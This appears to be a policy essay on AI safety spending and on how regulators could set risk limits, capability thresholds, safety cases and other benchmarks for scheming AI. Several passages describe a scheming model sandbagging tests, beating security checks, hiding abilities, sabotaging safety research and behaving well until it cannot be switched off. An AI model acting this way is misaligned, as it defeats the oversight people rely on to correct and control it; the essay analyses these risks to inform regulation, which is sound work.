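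*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering what incentives it would have to help them. This objection concerns an earlier step between scheming and catastrophe, namely whether a scheming AI would act against people.

### What people spend now

Nobody publishes a complete total for AI safety spending, and philanthropy is the best-documented part. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of the main donors, gives figures that add up to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. More than half of the 2026 total would come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because donors fund each other. *A genealogy of AI safety* claims that government funding overtook philanthropy around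 2023, and counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety startups. If government funding still exceeds philanthropy, total spending is at least twice the philanthropic amount.

Companies disclose much less. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how it divides its computing power. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reports that about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. Anthropic called the figure conservative, because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Soni adds that safety's share was 12 percent in research carried out by AI, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says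 AI-driven work used 12 percent of research computing.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, six percent of a full year's spending would be roughly $0.7 billion. This figure leaves out salaries and assumes that one week in July was typical. It may also understate the effort, because safety research generally needs less computing power than training a leading model, a point that IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) attributes to Anthropic. The company's draft IPO prospectus does not disclose what it spends on safety research and describes the returns on it as unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

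Philanthropic spending and Anthropic's spending on computing total about $2.5 billion for 2026, or just under 0.01 percent of American GDP. Governments and other companies would add to this, but the total would have to be more than a hundred times that amount to reach 1 percent of GDP, the level that Jones thought was usually justified.

Some proposals tie safety spending to the size of the AI industry instead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. For Anthropic, a third of research computing would be about $4 billion a year. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. Neither share comes from a cost test. Both are easier to audit than a reduction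 in risk, but a developer could meet them with research that achieves nothing.

### What the money might fail to buy

The objection that extra money may buy little safety is the most serious, because a programme's value falls in proportion to its effectiveness. There is some evidence that research on well-defined problems can be cheap. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine AI agents worked on a safety research task for 800 hours in total, using about $18,000 of computing. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap on the task, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. But that task had a score, and research on scheming often lacks a reliable one. If the agents doing the research were scheming, they could also sabotage it.

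Safety work can also speed up the development of more dangerous systems. Suppose a new technique cuts a system's risk by a tenth, from 0.5 to 0.45 percent, but also makes AI so much more useful that the developer releases a stronger system with a risk of 0.6 percent. The spending has then raised the total risk. Gan's model includes this effect. A regulator in the model divides one company's computing power between customers, safety and capability research, and loses little by fixing the safety share in advance unless safety research also advances capability.

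Gan also considers where the extra computing power should come from. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of development unchanged, while taking it from capability research slows development and gives safety work more time. In a scenario with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety, with more of it moved early on, lowers the chance to 14 percent. These figures follow from assumptions about risk and are not estimates of it. Which source costs less depends partly on how much computing power a company already gives to research. In the model, capability research is the cheaper source for a company that devotes more than about 64 percent of its computing power to research. Gan interprets one leading developer's accounts as showing that at least 73 percent of its computing power goes to uses other than serving paying customers. If so, taking the extra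 from capability research would be cheaper for that company and would also slow its development.

FERC warns that reducing one risk at a dam can create new and poorly understood ones, and that in such cases the owner may do better to leave the dam alone. For AI, this is a reason to assess each proposal separately, including its effect on the pace of development.

A third worry is that companies will treat safety spending as permission to carry on. A developer could announce a billion-dollar safety programme and cite it as proof that the company is acting responsibly. The industries' rules give no such permission, because when the risk is above the limit, spending counts only if it reduces the risk. Jones's calculation does not justify carrying on either, because he assumes that AI will go ahead and does not ask whether it should.

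### Why spending needs a lower credence than stopping

If a schemer has a 2 percent chance of acting and succeeding, and that risk is spread over ten years, it exceeds HSE's upper boundary of one in 10,000 a year when the probability of scheming is above 5 percent. A regulator could then refuse the system. The risk falls below the lower boundary, one in a million a year, when the probability of scheming is under 0.05 percent. Between those two probabilities, a developer may proceed but has to keep paying for precautions. Someone who thinks the experts' 25 percent estimate is 100 times too high would reject a halt under this rule but still require safety spending.

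An ordinary cost test supports the same conclusion. Spending a billion dollars passes the test if it saves 100 lives, which means lowering each American's risk of death by about one in 3.4 million. Under the middle guesses, the spending would have to remove 1/17,000 of the risk from scheming. If someone puts the chance of scheming at 1 percent instead of 25 percent, it would have to remove 1/680, which is still a modest amount to expect from a good research programme.

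A halt would cost far more. If advanced AI would add only 2 percent to American GDP, a halt would cost about $580 billion a year. Removing the 0.5 percent risk is worth $17 trillion, which would cover the cost of a halt for about 30 years. If the chance of scheming is 1 percent, removing the risk is worth $680 billion, which would cover about 14 months. Larger benefits from AI would shorten both periods, and counting other countries or future generations would lengthen them.

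Unlike research, a halt would work against scheming even if nobody ever learned how to detect it, as long as every developer complied. So a person who thinks safety research is hopeless has little reason to support spending on it. If she also thinks scheming is likely and dangerous, the industries' rules would lead her to refuse the system.

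## What do AI developers and governments use instead of a numerical limit?

AI developers mostly watch for dangerous abilities and describe the remaining risk in words. Governments mostly require developers to write and follow their own safety rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve AI companies with practice in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the twelve companies had both named a harm and said how likely it would have to be for the company to refuse to accept the risk.

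### Capability thresholds

A risk limit sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. A capability threshold describes something an AI system can do, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards before going further. Developers find capability thresholds easier to apply because they can test what a system does, whereas the probability of harm also depends on who wants to misuse the system and how well society has prepared.

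In 2023, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a company policy for keeping AI risk at an acceptable level, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The first company piloted one that September. Regulators also use a cruder measure, the amount of computing that went into training. The EU's AI Act puts general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train into a stricter category. Koessler and colleagues think this works only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

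They also saw a weakness in capability thresholds that a company sets on their own. It might allow much more risk from a model's ability to act autonomously than from its knowledge of biology, and never notice. In 2024 they advised companies to work in this order:

1. Choose a risk limit.
2. Map the routes by which an AI system could cause the harm.
3. Find the abilities at which the risk would exceed the limit, and make those the capability thresholds.

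After that, companies should rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because capability tests are much more reliable than risk estimates. Exceeding the risk limit might require a company to inform its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, but it would not determine the company's decision.

An invented example shows how this could work for scheming. If the chance of scheming is 25 percent and the limit is one in 10,000 a year over ten years, a schemer must have less than a one in 250 chance of acting and succeeding. Suppose a schemer would certainly act and would have to get past ten independent security checks. If it beat each check 58 percent of the time, it would beat all ten about once in 250 attempts. The capability threshold is therefore a 58 percent success rate against a single check. A developer can measure the model's success rate by instructing a copy to try to beat a check.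 Under a limit of one in a million a year, the threshold would fall to 36 percent. But if there were only five checks, the threshold under the one in 10,000 limit would be 33 percent, so miscounting the checks can matter as much as making the limit a hundred times stricter.

A schemer could stay below the threshold in this example by deliberately doing badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests for misuse have this flaw to a much smaller degree.

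Koessler and colleagues thought the main advantage of a risk limit was that it deals directly with harm to society, whereas an ability is only a rough sign of possible harm. Without a limit set in advance, a company can also assess its risk first and then decide that it is acceptable. But a limit gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. They suggested that different experts estimate each step, so that nobody can control the total. For scheming, one group could estimate the chance that a system is a schemer, another the chance that it acts, and a third the chance that it succeeds.

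Companies have mostly adopted the capability thresholds without the risk limits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, which they could define by capability, estimated risk or other factors. OpenAI still prefers a capability-based approach. In September 2026, its head of global affairs asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

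OpenAI's model Astra is an example of a system that crossed a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the top level for cyberattack abilities in the company's safety policy. OpenAI paused some of its work and strengthened its safeguards. On 1 September it announced that Astra had crossed the threshold and that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later it began to release the model. Crossing the threshold triggered more protection, as OpenAI's policy intended, but this kind of threshold can't be used to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable, which is what Koessler and colleagues wanted the risk limit for.

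### "Very low" risk

Anthropic rates the risk of misalignment in words. In a February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, the company judged the overall risk "very low but not negligible". It defined sabotage as autonomous actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, excluding cases in which a person's harmful intentions play the central role. Scheming would be an obvious cause of such actions.

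Later ratings kept the phrase "very low" while the risk rose. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on its pre-release tests, rated the alignment risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 listed no new concerning alignment properties. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the full rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Mythos Preview was an especially capable model from earlier in the year.

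Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the increase, but a reader cannot tell how large it was or whether the risk is now above a limit that a nuclear regulator would recognise. Suppose the risk started at one in 100,000 a year and doubled with each of four releases. A reasonable person could have called it "very low" every time, even though it would end at one in 6,250, above HSE's upper boundary of one in 10,000.

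Some of the ratings also depend on comparisons between models. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This is a sensible way to judge dangerous knowledge, because a weaker model can usually teach an attacker less. It is less reassuring about scheming, because a weaker model with different training might be a schemer even if the stronger one is not, although it would be less likely to succeed.

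Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, introduced under its 2026 policy, which assess catastrophic risk given both its models' abilities and its safeguards. These reports lag behind events. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August edition covered the period up to 15 July, and thinks a month is now a long time.

These ratings are consistent with the high estimates from worried researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic. Anthropic rated existing models, while Carlsmith and Hubinger estimated the danger from future, more capable ones. The ratings would become evidence against the high estimates only if they stayed low as models approached human ability and the tests behind them could detect a schemer.

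### Safety cases

A safety case, which British nuclear operators already need for their licences, asks more of a developer than a rating does. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe it as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for advanced AI typically rely on three kinds of argument:

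- An inability argument claims that the system could not cause the harm even if it tried. This is the easiest to make for a weak system, and it expires as systems improve.
- A control argument claims that monitoring and other safeguards would prevent the harm even if the system were a schemer.
- An alignment argument claims that the system is unlikely to attempt the harm. Scheming is most damaging to this one, because the evidence for it is mostly good behaviour.

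A safety case applies only "in a given context", so a control argument for a model that answers customers' questions would not cover the same model writing its developer's security software. A system may also be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. OpenAI wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. A developer that takes this seriously would need a safety case before a large training run, and again before release.

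### What companies have promised

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI set 65 criteria for good risk management, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Two researchers gave the initial scores, from 0 to 100 percent, and two others checked them all for consistency. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

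The assessors scored only the written frameworks, so a company could score badly despite good unwritten practices or score well while breaking its promises. They also had a connection to G42, an Emirati company that came third, because SaferAI had helped write its framework.

Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere was last with 8. Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, the part closest to an industrial limit, with 22 percent, ahead of OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. Almost all the others scored below 10. No company described a process for choosing its tolerance, and almost none had sought advice from outsiders or the public.

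OpenAI and xAI set thresholds for harm, but neither stated how probable such harm could be before the company would stop. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For misuse, xAI set its threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. The Bureau of Reclamation's chart for dams also limits probability, to one in 100,000 a year for a failure that would kill 100 people and one in a million a year for one that would kill thousands.

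The frameworks were weakest on the dangers closest to scheming. Google DeepMind had defined levels of "instrumental reasoning" at which a model might become able to undermine human control, but it called them exploratory and set no criteria for acceptable risk at those levels. xAI set a risk tolerance for misuse but not for loss of control. The median score on measures against loss of control was 6 percent, and the companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

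Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young industry. They calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Such a company would get 75 percent on governance, so most companies could improve by copying others. It would get only 39 percent on risk analysis, which suggests that some necessary methods do not exist yet.

Some frameworks had become vaguer. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration, but the next version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 policy, so its score for Anthropic applies to rules the company has since replaced.

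### Limits set by governments

California law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a commitment to act "as appropriate".

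Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories have to model the most serious risks and send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. The code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, normally as measurable tiers of capability, adds a safety margin, and may go ahead only if it judges that the risk meets those criteria. The code covers loss of control, so a framework with no criterion for misalignment would struggle to satisfy it, though the company decides how strict that criterion is.

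OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company intends to meet both the European and the Californian rules. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models that it uses only internally, where the danger is that a model gets around the people overseeing it. Few other rules of this kind cover a scheming model before its release.

A stricter proposal would take the choice of limit away from companies. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* suggests that regulators require developers to model their risks step by step, have independent experts audit the results, and show before deployment that a system's risks fall within limits society has set in advance through democratic debate. It also warns against treating scores on capability tests as risk estimates, because a score is only one input to a model of how harm happens.

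The same work compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and finds that all five combine probabilities with requirements that apply whatever the probability. The FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe is one such requirement. Nobody can yet give an equally firm guarantee about a large AI model, because its developers do not design its inner workings and only partly understand them. The proposal therefore includes research on AI systems that could be proven safe.

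### Four possible benchmarks

Regulators could judge scheming by at least four benchmarks, which differ most in what happens while nobody knows whether a system is a schemer.

| Benchmark | What someone must establish | What happens while the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed numerical limit | The estimated risk is below a stated probability | Depends on whose estimate the regulator uses |
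| Burden of proof | The developer has shown that the system is safe enough | The system waits |
| ALARP | The developer has taken every reasonably practicable precaution | The system may go ahead with precautions, unless the risk is plainly unacceptable |
| Limited, justified and modifiable risk | The harm has credible bounds, the risk is fair to those who bear it, and people can revise the decision | The system starts on a small scale |

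A fixed limit would have required Anthropic to replace "very low" with a number before it released Claude Opus 5 in July. If the regulator had applied HSE's upper boundary to the company's own estimate, the release would almost certainly have gone ahead, because a company whose estimate was above the limit would have had a strong reason to recheck its figures. The regulator would have needed its own estimate to reach a different result.

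Companies could also get around a fixed limit by dividing the risk into smaller pieces. Until 2016, American rules for rocket launches set a limit of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The FAA then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. A developer that applied the full limit separately to each of ten ways a schemer might cause a catastrophe could accept ten times the intended risk.

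The choice of limit is also open to lobbying, because an AI company could find a precedent for almost any figure it wanted. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A risk of one in 10,000 a year is unacceptable under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is one in a billion.

The burden of proof would have supported OpenAI's decision in August to hold back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as wanting to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", using smaller training runs and tests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced the hold on 18 August and restarted the run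 on 28 August. OpenAI both made the case for restarting and judged whether it was good enough. If a regulator had demanded an alignment argument, the run might still be on hold, because good behaviour in small runs is weak evidence against scheming. A regulator that accepted a control argument could have allowed the run to resume once the monitoring was strong enough.

A developer could game this benchmark by choosing the easiest argument to make and the tests that its system is likely to pass. Safety cases have failed this way before. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A safety case is worth much more if somebody with no stake in the result tries to refute it.

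ALARP fits OpenAI's treatment of the rest of its work on Astra. In August OpenAI required its strictest security for any work involving the model, and kept many projects on hold until it had moved them to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment research first. Suppose the delay cost $5 billion. If a life is valued at $10 million and only Americans are counted, the delay would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test if it cut the risk of extinction by one in 680,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, a cut of one in 6.8 million would be enough. ALARP would almost certainly have required the pause. Moving safety research first was also sensible, since delaying it reduces safety.

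Developers could exaggerate the cost of a precaution or leave the best ones off the list. They could also influence which precautions are practicable. If nobody funds research on detecting schemers, no detector will exist, and no developer can fail ALARP by not using one. Koessler and colleagues also report criticisms that the rule is vague and may discourage innovation.

Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, offer the fourth benchmark. They were writing about robots that keep learning after people start using them, and did not discuss scheming. They argue that nobody can fully align such a machine, so designers should ask when the remaining misalignment is acceptable. They compare the problem to a playground, where children will fall whatever the designers do, but the designers can limit the height of the fall and put something soft underneath. The remaining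 risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is limited. This depends on how many people it reaches, how long the harm lasts and whether anyone can undo it, as well as on its probability. A low probability does not make an irreversible catastrophe acceptable.
- It is justified, given who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it and who could get protection or compensation.
- People can revise their assessment of it as conditions change.

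OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case that comes close to meeting these conditions. The company had given a few staff access to a model that can work on a task for a long time, and it paused access when the model failed in ways its tests had not covered. It built new tests from the failures, began monitoring the model's whole course of action, gave users more control, and then restored limited access. The fourth benchmark would probably have allowed both the first trial and the restored access, because few people used the model and OpenAI could withdraw it, and did. Whether the risk was justified is harder to judge, because people outside the company had no say and might also have suffered if the model had escaped.

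The easiest way to abuse this benchmark is to call a decision reversible when it is not. Withdrawing a model does not remove flaws it has already hidden in software, or recover a copy that has left the company. Van Lier and colleagues also want designers to make a machine predictable enough that people know roughly what it can and cannot do. A scheming model would undermine this condition by hiding some of its abilities. It might also behave well in every small trial and act only once nobody could switch it off, so a gradual release that works well for a careless system could falsely reassure people about a deceitful one.

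The older industries combine these benchmarks. HSE uses a limit together with ALARP, and the FAA adds a rule against single failures to its probabilities. A combination would be harder to game than any one benchmark, but only if someone other than the developer checked the evidence. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve companies. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and none had promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.
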